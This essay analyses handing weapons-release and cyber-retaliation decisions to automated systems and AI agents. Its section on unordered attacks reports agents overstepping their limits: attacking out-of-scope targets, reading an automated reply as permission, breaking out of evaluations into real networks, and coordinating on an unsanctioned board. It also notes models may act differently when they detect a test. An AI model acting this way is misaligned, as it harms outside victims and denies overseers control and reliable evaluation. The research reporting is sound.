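Carvelli, then a major in the US Army, makes the military case for delegation by comparing two ways to cut an enemy's communications, bombing a building and infecting a router with a virus. A commander can approve the bomb in minutes but must ask the president or the secretary of defense for permission to use the virus. Commanders therefore choose the bomb, even when the virus would kill nobody and the damage would cost less to repair.

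Carvelli's remedy is a list of attacks that national leaders approve in advance, all with reversible effects:

- Flooding a website or server with traffic, and later stopping the flood.
- Encrypting important programs and later decrypting them.
- Scrambling software and data in a way that the attacker can undo.
- Deceiving the enemy into believing that something is damaged.

In one of Carvelli's examples, the United States encrypts systems at North Korea's two oil refineries and restores them after the fighting, which would be cheaper than rebuilding bombed refineries. But Carvelli also says the attack would affect food production, and restoring the computers would not undo the harm to people who had missed meals. Restoration also requires the victim to receive a key that works, which is the same problem as cancelling a timed implant.

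Advocates of central control point out that a commander sees only part of the situation. An attack may destroy access that an intelligence agency has spent years developing, pass through an ally's network, or reach systems connected with nuclear forces. A 2013 think-tank report quoted by Feaver and Geers found neither procedures nor tools robust enough to justify more than very limited delegation of offensive authority. That judgment is old, and Carvelli argues that estimates of collateral damage are improving, but better estimates would also speed up central approval.

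Carvelli has the stronger argument when a war is already under way. If a commander may already bomb a building, requiring a president's permission for a milder attack on the same target makes little sense, as long as someone has checked for conflicts with other operations. The argument does not apply to peacetime retaliation, where the government has not yet decided to use force and may not know whom to use it against.

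Reversibility also weakens a threat of punishment, because an attacker has less to fear from retaliation if it expects the victim to reverse all the damage afterwards. Reversibility suits compellence better, since a state can offer to undo the damage once the other side complies.

### Nuclear and cyber retaliation compared

The five main differences affect deterrence in different ways.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Cyber retaliation | Consequence for deterrence |
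|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Usually quick for a missile attack | Often slow, and open to deception | Attackers may hope to escape punishment, and innocent states may suffer it |
| Visibility | The owner can show the weapons | Showing the access may destroy it | The threat stays vague and is easier to doubt |
| Reliability | Mostly under the owner's control | Depends on the target's updates and repairs | Even a firm commitment may produce nothing |
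| Reversibility | None | Often partial | Mistakes cost less, but so does the punishment |
| Scale | Can destroy a country | Usually limited and temporary | A small chance of retaliation no longer deters |

The earlier formula for the attacker's choice shows how these differences combine. Let a be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker correctly, r the chance that the retaliation works, and w the chance that the victim carries it out. The overall chance of retaliation is then p = a × r × w. The attacker's gain is 1 in every row, and all the numbers are invented.

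| Arrangement | a | r | w | p | Attacker's loss | Threshold for p | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, reluctant leaders decide | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Cyber, leaders decide quickly | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 21% | 3 | 25% | No |
| Cyber, automatic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 35% | 3 | 25% | Yes |
| Cyber, automatic, with a 15% chance of being hit for someone else's attack | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 35% | 3 | 36% | No |
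| Leaders investigate first and may use other means | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 43% | 3 | 25% | Yes |

Automation raises only w. It cannot identify the attacker or keep the access open, so in this example p stays at 35% however firmly the state commits itself. Leaders who take longer can raise a, and they can raise r by replying with sanctions or military force if the cyber access is lost. The American cyber strategy of March 2026 reserves this option, stating that responses will not be limited to the "cyber realm", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

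The attacker's loss matters as much as the probabilities. Automatic cyber retaliation changes the outcome only when that loss is between about 1.9 and 3.8. Below this range, even automatic retaliation fails to deter, and above it, the leaders' quick decision is enough without automation. If the attacker also faces a 15% chance of punishment for somebody else's attack, the range shrinks to between about 3.3 and 3.8.

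## Handing release decisions to AI systems

In the cyber example, automation made retaliation more likely only by removing the leaders' hesitation. A fixed rule cannot investigate an attack or find a new way into a network after the old one closes. An AI agent might do both, which would make it more useful as a delegate but less predictable. There is no public record of AI agents deciding by themselves when to use military weapons, but armed forces have decades of experience with machines that fire automatically in defence.

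### Defences that fire by themselves

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without an order. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in around five seconds. No officer could approve each shot in that time, so the crew instead decides whether to switch on the automatic mode.

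A ship's automatic anti-missile gun deters by denial, and it avoids the credibility problem that led strategists to think about automating retaliation. A captain always wants to shoot down a missile that is about to hit the ship, so an attacker has no reason to expect the captain to hesitate, and automating the decision only makes the response faster.

Automating release does not remove the always/never dilemma, the difficulty of ensuring that a weapon always fires when it should and never when it shouldn't. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby. In February 1991 the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode during an Iraqi missile attack. The gun fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

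American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) attributes these deaths to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

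The Defense Science Board later found that the army had run Patriot largely automatically and trained its operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot units engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny error rate was likely to result in deaths.

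Defence against intercontinental missiles also leaves little time for a human decision. A missile is easiest to see during its boost phase, while its engines are burning and before it releases warheads and decoys. This phase lasts about three minutes for a solid-fuel missile and four for a liquid-fuel one. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that could strike during the boost phase.

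A defense that must hit missiles while their engines burn becomes more expensive with each second spent deciding whether to fire, because it needs more interceptors. If the engines burn for 180 seconds and sensors need 50 seconds to confirm the launch, an interceptor has 130 seconds to arrive. The distance it can cover is roughly proportional to the time left, and the area it can protect is proportional to the square of that distance. If an official takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the state needs about 1.7 times as many interceptors as it would with no delay. A one-minute delay raises that to about 3.4 times as many.

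A government that builds this system will therefore have a strong financial reason to let it fire automatically. A mistaken interception would do far less harm than mistaken retaliation, but it might destroy a peaceful space rocket, and the rocket's owner might see that as the start of a war. The government could reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only in a crisis and only against launches from certain areas.

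Automatic defence may also push an opponent towards automatic retaliation, which could make the opponent's weapons more dangerous. An article from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy asks whether states worried about Golden Dome might come to see automation as a necessary part of their own deterrent. According to the article, only Russia has shown willingness to field a fully autonomous nuclear-armed system, an underwater drone called Poseidon that is still under development.

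### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to miss events that a machine fails to report, and to follow its advice when better evidence contradicts it. In an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, which Horowitz cites, participants who had a very reliable but imperfect monitoring aid did worse than those who had none. Those with the aid sometimes followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators.

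Horowitz also cites the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner as a case of pilots trusting the autopilot over their own judgement. But the French accident investigation found that the autopilot had switched itself off more than four minutes before the plane hit the sea, and that the crew lost control while flying by hand. The crash is better evidence that people who rarely do a task themselves cope badly when they suddenly have to take over from a machine. An officer who has watched a reliable weapon system for years would be in a similar position if it failed in a crisis.

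People can also trust an AI system too little. Horowitz expects users of a new technology to trust it too much at first, then too little, often after accidents, and only later about as much as it deserves. He thinks the early period of excessive trust carries the most risk for strategic stability, but excessive doubt can also do harm if officers ignore a program that has correctly identified a false alarm. In missile warning, a little too much doubt may be useful, because a sceptical officer is more likely to notice the program's occasional mistake.

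Training can reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Training does less to address a problem Kimball (2026) raises in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Commanders under pressure may receive a software-generated menu of options that may leave out a creative way to end the crisis. An officer who is properly sceptical of every listed option may still not think of the missing one.

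Automation bias affects deterrence because adversaries may count on a human check that barely works. A state might jam a radar or fly close to a border in a crisis if it expects a cautious officer to question the machine's recommendations. It would take fewer such risks if it knew that the officer almost always approved them.

### From a fixed rule to an AI delegate

Unlike a tripwire, an AI system would have to interpret its instructions. A system with orders to retaliate for "a crippling attack on the country" might recognize an attack that nobody had foreseen. This strengthens deterrence, because an attacker could not safely stay just outside the rule, as it could with Kahn's doomsday machine. But the system may also interpret its orders in a way its owners did not intend, and the owners may find out only when it acts. Human officers misread orders too, though they usually share much unwritten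 knowledge with the people who wrote them.

An AI system's speed is most useful for denial, meaning stopping an attack, as with the Phalanx ship-defense gun. Retaliation for a nuclear attack gains much less from speed, because missile submarines can wait for days. In both cases, faster release leaves the owner less time to catch an error. The Modern War Institute cites a 1960 warning that human control might be "nullified by the slowness of our actions".

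Copies of the same AI system may also fail in the same way. Suppose a false alarm reaches seven command posts, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a real attack.

| Who judges the alarm | At least one of seven errs | Two chosen posts both err | All seven err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven officers, errors independent | 6.8% | 0.01% | Practically never |
| Seven copies that always agree | 1% | 1% | 1% |

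Replacing independent officers with identical copies of one AI system makes a mistake somewhere in the system less likely, because the copies tend to err together. But it also defeats the rule that two posts must agree. If each officer errs independently one time in a hundred, that rule makes an error a hundred times less likely, whereas two identical copies would make the same mistake and agree on it. When a preliminary command was sent by mistake in the 1970s, most Soviet missile divisions recognized the error, but identical software might have obeyed the command in every division.

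In practice, copies of an AI system would not always agree, because they may receive different data and their output can be partly random. Officers are not fully independent either, because they have had the same training. But an enemy who stole a copy of the system could look for its weaknesses in private and exploit them at every post at once.

An adversary would also find it hard to predict what an AI system with release authority would do, which could strengthen or weaken deterrence. The uncertainty may frighten a target into backing down, as it perhaps did with the British MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's third study. But a target that cannot tell what would trigger the system has less to gain from restraint and more reason to attack the system first.

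An AI delegate might not carry out a legitimate order. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes making its model refuse a wider range of requests from users the company considers high-risk. A military would have to remove such refusals and then show that none would reappear in untested situations.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, considers it unlikely that any government would delegate a nuclear launch to AI, now or later. He argues that political leaders do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. In China, launch authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned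 nuclear decisions. At the Pentagon, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat", according to an interview with the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks.

This argument is persuasive for leaders who expect to survive an attack. Eisenhower also guarded the decision closely, but he delegated it to his commanders because he had to plan for his own death. A leader who fears a decapitation strike and distrusts the army might prefer to delegate the decision to software. Horowitz expects the temptation to do so to be greatest for vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, and for autocrats who worry that their soldiers would disobey a launch order.

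### The flash war argument

In a flash war, opposing automated systems would react to each other and escalate a conflict before people could stop them. The term comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and then quickly regained much of the loss. Regulators traced the fall to one large automated sell order in a volatile market. High-speed trading programs then traded the same futures contracts back and forth, more than 27,000 of them in 14 seconds. Prices steadied after the Chicago exchange paused trading in those contracts for five seconds.

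For something similar to happen between armed forces, several conditions must hold at once:

- Both sides let their systems respond to each other without approval.
- Each response is, on average, stronger than the action that provoked it.
- Many responses take place before people understand what is going on.
- The systems control weapons that do serious harm, or leaders feel forced to follow up with such weapons.

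Whether an exchange of attacks escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side answers with 1.2 times the force used against it, the force grows about 38-fold after 20 responses, but if each answers with 0.8 times the force, it shrinks to about 1% of the original. People who warn of flash wars usually stress speed, which determines whether those 20 responses take a minute or a day, and so whether anyone can intervene.

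Interactions between automated systems are in some ways more dangerous in war than in a stock market. An exchange can halt all trading at once, and after the 2010 crash the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. Two hostile states have no shared authority that can halt them both, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Singer adds that states hide what their military AI can do, so two rival systems will probably interact for the first time in a real confrontation. Trading programs had interacted every day before the 2010 crash, and it still surprised their owners.

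In other ways war is slower than a market, because aircraft have to reach their targets and launchers run out of missiles. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres cannot spread a conflict far beyond its own ship. Cyber operations come closest to the speed of a market, but the most damaging ones require attackers to prepare access in advance.

Horowitz argues that the risk is more limited. He accepts that the pace of AI-driven conventional warfare could make leaders fear losing before they have time to think, and could push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation. But he argues that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, and that the American armed forces have already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate. Nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war that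 goes badly, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence.

In his view, the outcome depends above all on how confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability. The United States, which has that confidence, decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber for nuclear missions. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons.

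The war with Iran in 2026 gives this view some support. According to Singer, all parties used AI, and one military analysis called the hunt for Iranian launchers a "90-second war" that went on for months. Machine-speed operations on that scale did not lead to a runaway exchange of strikes. But the war did not test the conditions that matter most, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and the AI systems were mostly finding targets for people to strike.

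Horowitz relies on testing more than the Patriot record justifies. The Defense Science Board noted that problems identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises before 2003, and the army deployed the system anyway. Horowitz acknowledges that the risk is higher where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, because an attack in a conventional war could then endanger nuclear forces. A flash war seems unlikely to reach nuclear weapons without any human decision. It is more plausible that a fast conventional or cyber exchange would leave frightened leaders a few minutes to decide whether to use them.

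Singer calls that second danger "flash war". He estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten minutes. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and American leaders had time to drop them.

### What AI agents can do inside a network

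Evaluators have measured some of the abilities that an AI delegate would need for cyber warfare. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated organizations that the models attack. One range, called The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, making it the second model to do so.

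In December 2026 AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their length and cost. The last column below comes from a separate AISI study of attacks nobody had asked for, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

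| Model | Zero Energy | Median time and cost of a success | Completed an unrequested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No result reported | – | 0% of runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 | 29.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 | No result reported |

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than it had intended. The network was small and had no real users, and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that it can evade a capable security team.

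The models can probably do more than these results show. AISI expected that better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, also found a sharp increase in cyber capability in tests on real off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weakness.

Regaining lost access would be the most useful of these abilities for deterrence. In the earlier cyber example, retaliation worked 50% of the time, and leaders who decided quickly failed to deter the attacker. If AI agents raised the success rate to 60%, the overall chance of retaliation would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 25.2%, just above the attacker's threshold of 25%. The threat would then deter the attacker even though people still decided whether to carry it out. A military network with alert defenders would be much harder than Zero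 Energy, so the improvement might be smaller or nonexistent.

The length of the runs also weakens the case for automatic release. The median run took 15 hours, which is fast compared with the months that human operators may need, but not instantaneous. If an attack takes most of a day to prepare, a government loses little by having a person approve it before it does any damage.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

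An AI system with delegated authority must also stay within the limits of that authority. In September 2026 AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs of a simulated security test. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security.

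GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Pre-delegation depends on knowing whether a superior has consented or could not be reached. Eisenhower's commanders could act alone only if they could not reach the president.

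The percentages measure skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model may start an attack and fail to finish it. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models. The study's main weakness is that the model may have noticed that the environment was simulated and acted differently as a result. OpenAI reports from its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both results could be correct because the tests differ, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in its own result.

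Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation would be scored. Some 500 agents did not take part, which suggests that agents from one developer can fail together without all failing in the same way.

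According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July. If the agents had been military and the victim a rival state, that state might have retaliated before the agents' owner knew they were responsible.

AISI also had an incident that month. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the evaluation had begun on 25 July and OpenAI heard about the problem on 3 August. OpenAI says the instructions had identified which networks were in scope.

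In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Australia is a close ally of the United States, but a government on worse terms with Washington might have been slower to believe that an American company's agent had acted without orders.

None of these systems was a weapon, and the 29.2% does not estimate how often a military agent would exceed its orders. A military would write different instructions and could train its own models. But it would also want an agent that, like those in AISI's simulations, lacked the safeguards that normally block attacks. The evidence shows that a capable agent can attack outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, even when nobody intends to harm them. A state that threatened a rival with such an agent would have the same problem as one with an unreliable timer, because the rival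 might be attacked even after it complied.

### War games with people and with language models

RAND published the results of an early game on this subject in 2020. Players managed a crisis in East Asia involving China, Japan and the United States, in a future where autonomous weapons were common. They set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. The game illustrates how a flash war might begin, but a single game cannot show how likely such a war is.

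In more recent studies, language models make the decisions. In 2024 Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model used and how the researchers set up the task. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An AI delegate might therefore not reflect the temperament of the leader it represents.

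A 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. The models differed in how readily they recommended escalation. They also tended to recommend less escalatory action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. An adversary therefore could not safely assume that a model would recommend the same response to the same provocation for every country it advised.

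In the most widely reported simulation, from February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, which Singer summarizes less precisely as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way.

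Two of Payne's findings bear directly on advance release. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible, whereas the usual theory predicts that an adversary that believes a threat will hold back. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. If real systems behaved like this, it would be unwise to give one AI delegate a firm commitment and the other a deadline. But the study covered only 21 games, and developers had replaced these models by the end of the year.

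AI models' choices in simulated crises may not predict their choices in real ones. Games cause no real deaths, and the list of available moves can suggest nuclear use. The models were also trained on many novels and strategy texts in which crises get worse. Human players' choices in games may not predict real decisions either. Some teams in the game run by Schneider and colleagues used nuclear weapons, but no government has used one in war since 1945.

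This objection is weaker for software in one respect, because a president knows whether a crisis is a game or a war, while an AI system might receive much the same data in both and respond in the same way. But AISI's researchers suspected that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognized a simulation, and a model that does so might be more or less careful when the targets are real. Testers would need to observe the model in real crises to find out which.

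Singer objects that the simulations study a situation that will not arise, because leaders will neither hand the nuclear decision to a model nor blindly follow its advice. He may be right about the final decision, but the Pentagon already uses AI for intelligence analysis and planning, including in the war with Iran, as Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks. A model that tends to escalate could influence a war through the options it presents, even if a person makes every choice.

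## Ways to deter without releasing weapons in advance

A leader with six minutes to decide can hardly question the options a computer presents. States can address that problem more directly by ensuring that their weapons, their communications and someone with the authority to give orders would survive an enemy's first strike. Leaders could then wait without losing much, and an enemy would gain little by killing them.

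### Weapons that can wait

Missile submarines are the best-known remedy and among the most expensive. The British government estimates that its four new Dreadnought submarines will cost £31 billion, with another £10 billion in reserve, excluding new warheads and decades of running costs. On land, a state can dig more silos or put its missiles on trucks, both of which Su and colleagues list as possible responses to AI-assisted tracking. None of these remedies is permanent. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argued for mobile missiles because AI and better sensors threaten the survival of American submarines.

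Waiting is hardest for states with few missiles. Suppose the enemy's defences stop half the missiles a state fires in retaliation. The table uses invented numbers and treats each missile's chance of getting through as independent of what happens to the others.

| Force | Chance that each missile survives until launch | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
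| 400 in silos, state waits | 10% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 20 in silos, state waits | 10% | 1 | 36% |
| 40 in silos, state waits | 10% | 2 | 13% |
| 20 on mobile launchers, state waits | 50% | 5 | 0.3% |
| 20 in silos, state launches on warning | 100% | 10 | Practically zero |

The state with 400 missiles can absorb the attack and still retaliate. If the state with 20 missiles in silos waits, it has more than a one-in-three chance of being unable to retaliate effectively. Launching on warning removes that risk, but it leaves so little time that automating the launch becomes tempting. Mobile launchers reduce the risk nearly as much without requiring a rushed launch, and they help more than buying another 20 missiles for silos. However, a single intelligence success could expose all the launchers, and small nuclear powers fear that AI will make such a success more likely.

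In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at the Nur Khan air base, which lies near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. But faster analysis would not have settled whether the missile was nuclear, because radar cannot show what is inside it. Pakistan could be certain only by waiting for the missile to explode, and waiting makes sense only if enough Pakistani weapons would survive to retaliate.

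Launching on warning also requires a warning system, which many states cannot afford. China is thought to be building a layered network of radars and satellites, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range radars. For a poorer state that fears decapitation, it would be much cheaper to give its officers standing orders, as North Korea probably has.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. One likely reason is that the United States keeps a larger share of its deployed warheads on submarines. The discussion also considers whether future AI could make submarines easy to detect, which would make the American position more like Russia's.

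### Communications and successors

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if no order can reach them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an American command system that dates from the 1960s and relies on satellites that weapons can now attack. The military is replacing analogue parts with digital ones, which should make the system faster and more resilient but also gives hackers new ways in. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of modernizing nuclear command, communications and early warning at $79 billion over ten years, which few other countries could afford.

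A state can get some of the benefit of advance release by duplicating its communication channels, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. One bomb is unlikely to destroy a buried cable, a relay aircraft and a satellite, but a flaw in shared software could disable all three.

A state can easily name successors to order retaliation if its leader is killed. In January 2003 India announced that it had approved alternate chains of command for nuclear retaliation, without saying who belonged to them. Naming a successor does not release weapons in advance, because the successor decides after the attack, with the information available by then. Succession takes time, because someone has to confirm that the leader is dead, reach the successor and convince the crews that the new orders are genuine. It therefore works best for states whose weapons would still be usable hours after an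 attack.

The political risks of the alternatives to advance release can be a bigger obstacle than their expense. An autocrat who names an heir with nuclear authority creates a possible rival. A dictator with a small arsenal in fixed silos could have reason to reject every alternative, because he cannot afford submarines, does not trust a successor, and may lose his missiles before anyone can consult one.

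### Decide under attack

Since 1979 the United States has kept the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads hit. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) explains that planners allowed 30 minutes from warning to launch. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 to detect the attack, assess it, reach the president and decide.

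They support an alternative called "decide under attack", which James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded North American air defence, had proposed. It would work roughly as follows:

1. After a warning, the president orders some or all of the nuclear forces to carry out a delayed strike. Bombers might stay on the ground, so as not to alarm the other side if the warning is false.
2. Officials look for proof, such as confirmation from other sensors or the impact of a warhead.
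3. If the warning was false, the president cancels the strike.
4. If it was real, the strike can go ahead even if the president is dead or out of contact.

The main drawback is that the United States might lose many of its land-based missiles while it waited. Falcone and colleagues consider this acceptable. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike. Another analysis found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Falcone and colleagues also expect the posture to deter an enemy who hopes to paralyse the president with contradictory information.

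The name is somewhat misleading, because the fourth step is a form of advance release. The president gives the order before there is proof, and it remains in force if he can no longer communicate. If the crews must fire unless they receive a cancellation, the arrangement is a dead man's switch. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could make several sensors register a fake attack and then cut the president's communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that the delay would give officials time to find another channel, and that most channels would still work because no real attack had taken place.

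Crews could reduce the danger further if they had to confirm nuclear explosions before firing and did not treat silence as evidence of an attack. That would bring the American system closer to Perimeter. Even without these changes, the proposal seems safer than launching on warning, because the president can correct a mistake. It also seems safer than a permanent automatic system, because the order covers a single emergency. It would help the state with 20 missiles in silos much less, because that state would have to wait while its whole deterrent was under attack.

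### Safeguards and the hope they give an adversary

A state that still chooses to release weapons in advance can add safeguards. Each safeguard makes a false trigger less likely or less harmful, but also gives an adversary something to exploit.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What an adversary might try |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent confirmations | One faulty sensor cannot cause release | Blinding one of the two sensors |
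| Narrow conditions | Release requires, for example, nuclear explosions as well as lost contact | Killing the leaders with conventional weapons |
| Limited first response | A mistake does less damage | Accepting the limited strike as the price of attacking |
| Recall | Somebody can stop a weapon after release | Forging the recall or forcing someone to send it |
| Expiry | The system shuts down unless leaders renew it | Waiting, or killing the people who would renew it |

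Narrow conditions may exclude the attack a state fears most. If North Korea required a nuclear explosion as well as an attack on its command system, it would have fewer false triggers but lose its protection against a conventional decapitation strike.

Commanders can recall bombers but not missiles. Range officers can destroy a test missile in flight, but deployed American missiles have no self-destruct mechanism. One concern is that an enemy might learn how to trigger one.

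A limited first response weakens the threat. If the attacker's loss in the earlier example falls from 9 to 3, the chance of retaliation needed to deter the attacker rises from 10% to 25%.

How much the other safeguards weaken deterrence depends on how confident the adversary must be of defeating them before it will attack. If the adversary has a chance h of stopping the mechanism that retaliates 95% of the time, the chance of retaliation is 0.95(1 − h). An attacker deterred by a 10% chance of retaliation will attack only if h is above about 89%. If it takes a 50% chance to deter the attacker, h needs to be above only about 47%. States that can threaten enormous damage can therefore adopt several safeguards and still deter attacks, but states with weak threats can't, and they have the most reason to automate.

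### What governments have promised

The five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* compares the wording of these statements and lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. The table shows the main texts and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

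| Text | What it promises or requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French working paper, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Which actions are critical |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, analysis and advice before the decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out the president's nuclear decisions | Advice to the president; penalties |
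| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Cyber capabilities; much decision-support software |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Binding force; inspection |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field | Which steps that role includes |

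None of these texts restricts automatic retaliation with cyber weapons, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities and the others deal with nuclear weapons. The 2022 paper goes furthest on decision support because it includes the word "informing". The Trump administration repeated that word in May 2026 when it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

The pledges also allow some kinds of advance release. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders would have complied with all of the nuclear pledges, since people would have made every decision. A government could even claim that its leader exercised human control by switching on an automatic system. To rule out that claim, a pledge would have to require a human decision at the time of use, after the attack that prompts the response.

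Russia's wording is the least restrictive. The phrase "decisive role" easily covers a system that leaders activate and officers operate, as Perimeter probably is. In December 2024 Russia called human control of AI-enabled weapons an important constraint, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. This objection is partly fair, since there is no shared definition. In November 2025 China called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, which sounds broader than its statement with the United States but does not define control either.

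### American law and the Pentagon's directive

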